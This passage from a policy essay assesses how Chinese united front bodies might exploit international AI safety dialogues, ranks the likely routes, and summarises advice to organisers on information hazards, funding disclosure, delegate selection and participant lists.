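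I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute where Xue is dean, published its own English account of the Sanders panel, emphasising how far the four experts agreed and their call for closer international cooperation. An American university would probably also publicise a professor's event with a senator. A better sign of united front involvement would be an official who appears in the group photograph but not on the programme.

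### Which routes are most plausible

The table ranks the six ways by how plausibly a united front body would use them at an AI safety dialogue. The ranking is a judgement, since nobody has documented a case.

| Route, most plausible first | Body best placed | Nearest case | Evidence of a united front role in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using guests' prestige | CAST or the host institution | Chongqing forum | Weak, since CAST does not answer to a united front organ |
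| Spotting talent | A centre like Jinan's, or an overseas association | Jinan University files | Strong, if the files are genuine |
| Reporting on foreign participants | The employer's Party committee | Jinan's profiles of engineers | Strong for keeping profiles, but they did not come from a meeting |
| Influencing who attends | The employer | Companies' refusal to meet congressional advisers | None |
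| Collecting technical information | An intelligence service or the science ministry | Request for Mythos in Singapore | None |
| Steering the message | The foreign ministry or an intelligence service | China Reform Forum | None, since Joske attributes it to intelligence officers |

Prestige comes first, although the evidence in its closest case is weak, because it requires so little of anyone. Officials could report far more in an annual report about hosting a Turing Award winner than about the AI class in Dalian, and the guest wouldn't have to agree to anything or even know about it.

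Talent spotting fits the system's written duties at least as well, and there is better evidence for it. But a dialogue with a few dozen guests is an inefficient place to do it.

Reporting back ranks third. It would rank first if the ranking covered every Chinese state body, because someone will almost certainly report on a dialogue, but the report may never reach a united front office. United front involvement is even more doubtful in decisions about who attends, because an employer has plenty of its own reasons to send one person and not another.

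Secret direction of a dialogue's conclusions is the least plausible. It would need far more cooperation than a photograph or a follow-up email. At the 2025 IDAIS meeting in Shanghai, even an official who could count on all 15 signatories from Chinese institutions would have had to persuade 17 others, several of whom have spent years thinking about the subject. The IDAIS statements are also public, and they include demands for outside audits that Beijing has not adopted. Brookings says its dialogue with Tsinghua explores issues before governments have fully developed their positions, which makes it hard for officials to impose one.

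The published mandates may favour this answer unfairly, because the Party states its hopes for talent and friendship in its regulations but would be unlikely to publish a plan to manipulate a scientific statement. The mandates are therefore not enough evidence on their own. But the number of people who would have to go along with such a plan doesn't depend on what the Party publishes.

Quietly blocking a subject is much easier than secretly directing a dialogue, because one cautious delegate can keep the subject out of a statement that everyone must sign. Organisers could keep a private list of the subjects that participants raise and then drop. If the same subjects are dropped at every meeting with a Chinese delegation but not at similar meetings without one, that would suggest limits on the Chinese delegates, though it wouldn't show who set them.

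The table's ranking also doesn't account for harm. Some likely outcomes, such as a flattering article in a Chongqing newspaper, do little damage. A leaked method for building a more dangerous model is unlikely but could do a great deal, so it makes sense to spend more effort on protecting technical information than its place in the table suggests.

### Advice to organisers

The most detailed advice comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, drew on Track II handbooks, their own experience and past meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. They say they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues in particular, though Heide now runs the Safe AI Forum and has since gained much more.

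Guest and colleagues want participants who will keep to the rules of the meeting, know people in the bodies the meeting is meant to influence, and are ready to look beyond official positions. They expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans, on average, but do not think this is a reason to exclude them. Those ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say and should affect how others interpret them. Guest and colleagues also suggest inviting people with differing views of the other country, and guests from third countries, so that the meeting feels less like a contest between two powers. Finding guests from neutral countries is harder than it sounds, because of the ten countries that publish the most AI research, all but the United States, China and India are clear American allies.

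They advise organisers not to dwell on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as zero-sum. They also advise facilitators to make clear that everyone speaks only for themselves and to keep the conversation off wider relations between the countries. Otherwise a government may accuse the participants of conducting foreign policy without permission.

The main information hazard they identify is "capabilities diffusion", the spread of knowledge about how to build more powerful systems. They recommend a clear rule against sharing technical specifics, participants who are likely to respect it, and an agenda that favours concepts over details. An organiser might even leave out people who work directly on the most advanced models. They consider the added risk small, since a researcher who wants to share such knowledge can already publish it. This argument is convincing for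 people who intend to share, but less so for an engineer who unintentionally reveals too much in a late-night conversation with a stranger.

In their 2024 follow-up, Guest and Williams explain that participants might also reveal what their country's systems can do, either deliberately to build trust or accidentally when explaining which research a company is paying for. They list safer subjects, such as lessons from outside audits, experience with national regulation, and methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They also warn that sharing safety research can be harmful, because a technique that makes a model easier to steer usually makes it more useful.

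Guest and Williams did not examine whether attending a dialogue makes participants more vulnerable to espionage, and said they would welcome work on it. The same gap exists for talent spotting and the compiling of personal profiles, which depend little on a dialogue's agenda. American disclosure rules cover part of the problem, but they give no guidance on how to respond to a friendly first email.

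### Money, delegates and names

Disclosing funders is easy, and history suggests it is worth doing. Guest and colleagues recommend money from foundations that people don't associate with a party or with a hard or soft line on the other country. Pugwash lost credibility in America because much of its funding came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics thought biased towards communism. According to China Focus, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, rather than either government, fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which has held twelve rounds since October 2019. Organisers should also publish who pays for hotels and dinners at a meeting in China, since a united front body could most easily contribute unnoticed by paying for local hospitality.

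Participants can disclose their own ties in the same way. If everyone lists their employer, advisory posts and paid positions abroad, a seat on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference will be listed alongside an American's consultancy for the Pentagon. If a participant omits the seat despite a clear question, the organiser has a better reason to ask about the omission than about the seat itself.

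Technical limits work best when agreed in writing before anyone travels, because a guest can then decline a question by citing the rule, without seeming to distrust the person who asked. A company that receives visitors directly, as Maxwell reports OpenAI did with Concordia AI, has to set those limits itself.

In official talks, each government normally chooses its own delegates. If unofficial dialogues did the same, a host could not fill the foreign side with guests it finds agreeable, as the China Reform Forum did. But Chinese institutions would then choose the Chinese delegates with no outside check. A reasonable compromise is for each side to choose its delegates from people with agreed expertise, and for the organiser to invite them by name and ask for an explanation of late changes.

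The hardest choice is whether to publish participants' names. Guest and colleagues lean towards keeping secret who said what, but are unsure about the guest list, and suggest naming only participants who gain from the publicity. They don't think organisers can or should hide names from governments. A private list makes it harder for a centre like Jinan's to collect names from a website, and harder for a host to advertise its famous guests. But it also prevents journalists and other scientists from checking anyone's affiliations. The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering let journalists in partly so that nobody could dismiss it as a secret meeting of scientists. For most AI dialogues, it would probably be best to name the senior participants and let junior ones choose whether to be named.

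### What the precautions cost

Refusing everyone with a united front title would mostly exclude people who had been given no task. In the earlier hypothetical dialogue, the organiser would turn away more than 30 such people for every one who had been given a task. They would include many of the senior scientists the organiser most wanted to meet.

Using ancestry as a filter would be worse. An organiser who did this would be repeating the Jinan centre's method for the opposite purpose. It would exclude people such as a Toronto-born researcher with a Chinese surname and no tie to any Chinese body. It would also make the dialogue less useful, since bilingual researchers are often the first to notice when two people are using the same word to mean different things. The China Initiative was meant to combat theft, but it quickly frightened scientists who had stolen nothing.

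Exclusion need not be deliberate. A nervous organiser may leave someone off the guest list to avoid an awkward conversation with a sponsor, or warn only the ethnic Chinese guests about recruiters. Giving everyone the same ten-minute briefing and phone number to call is fairer and more useful, since the talent plans also recruit people with no Chinese ancestry.

Even careful organisers may face political criticism. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the investor Marc Andreessen criticised Sanders for including scientists from China. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could meet too. Within weeks, Bessent was speaking for the American side about its own AI dialogue with China.
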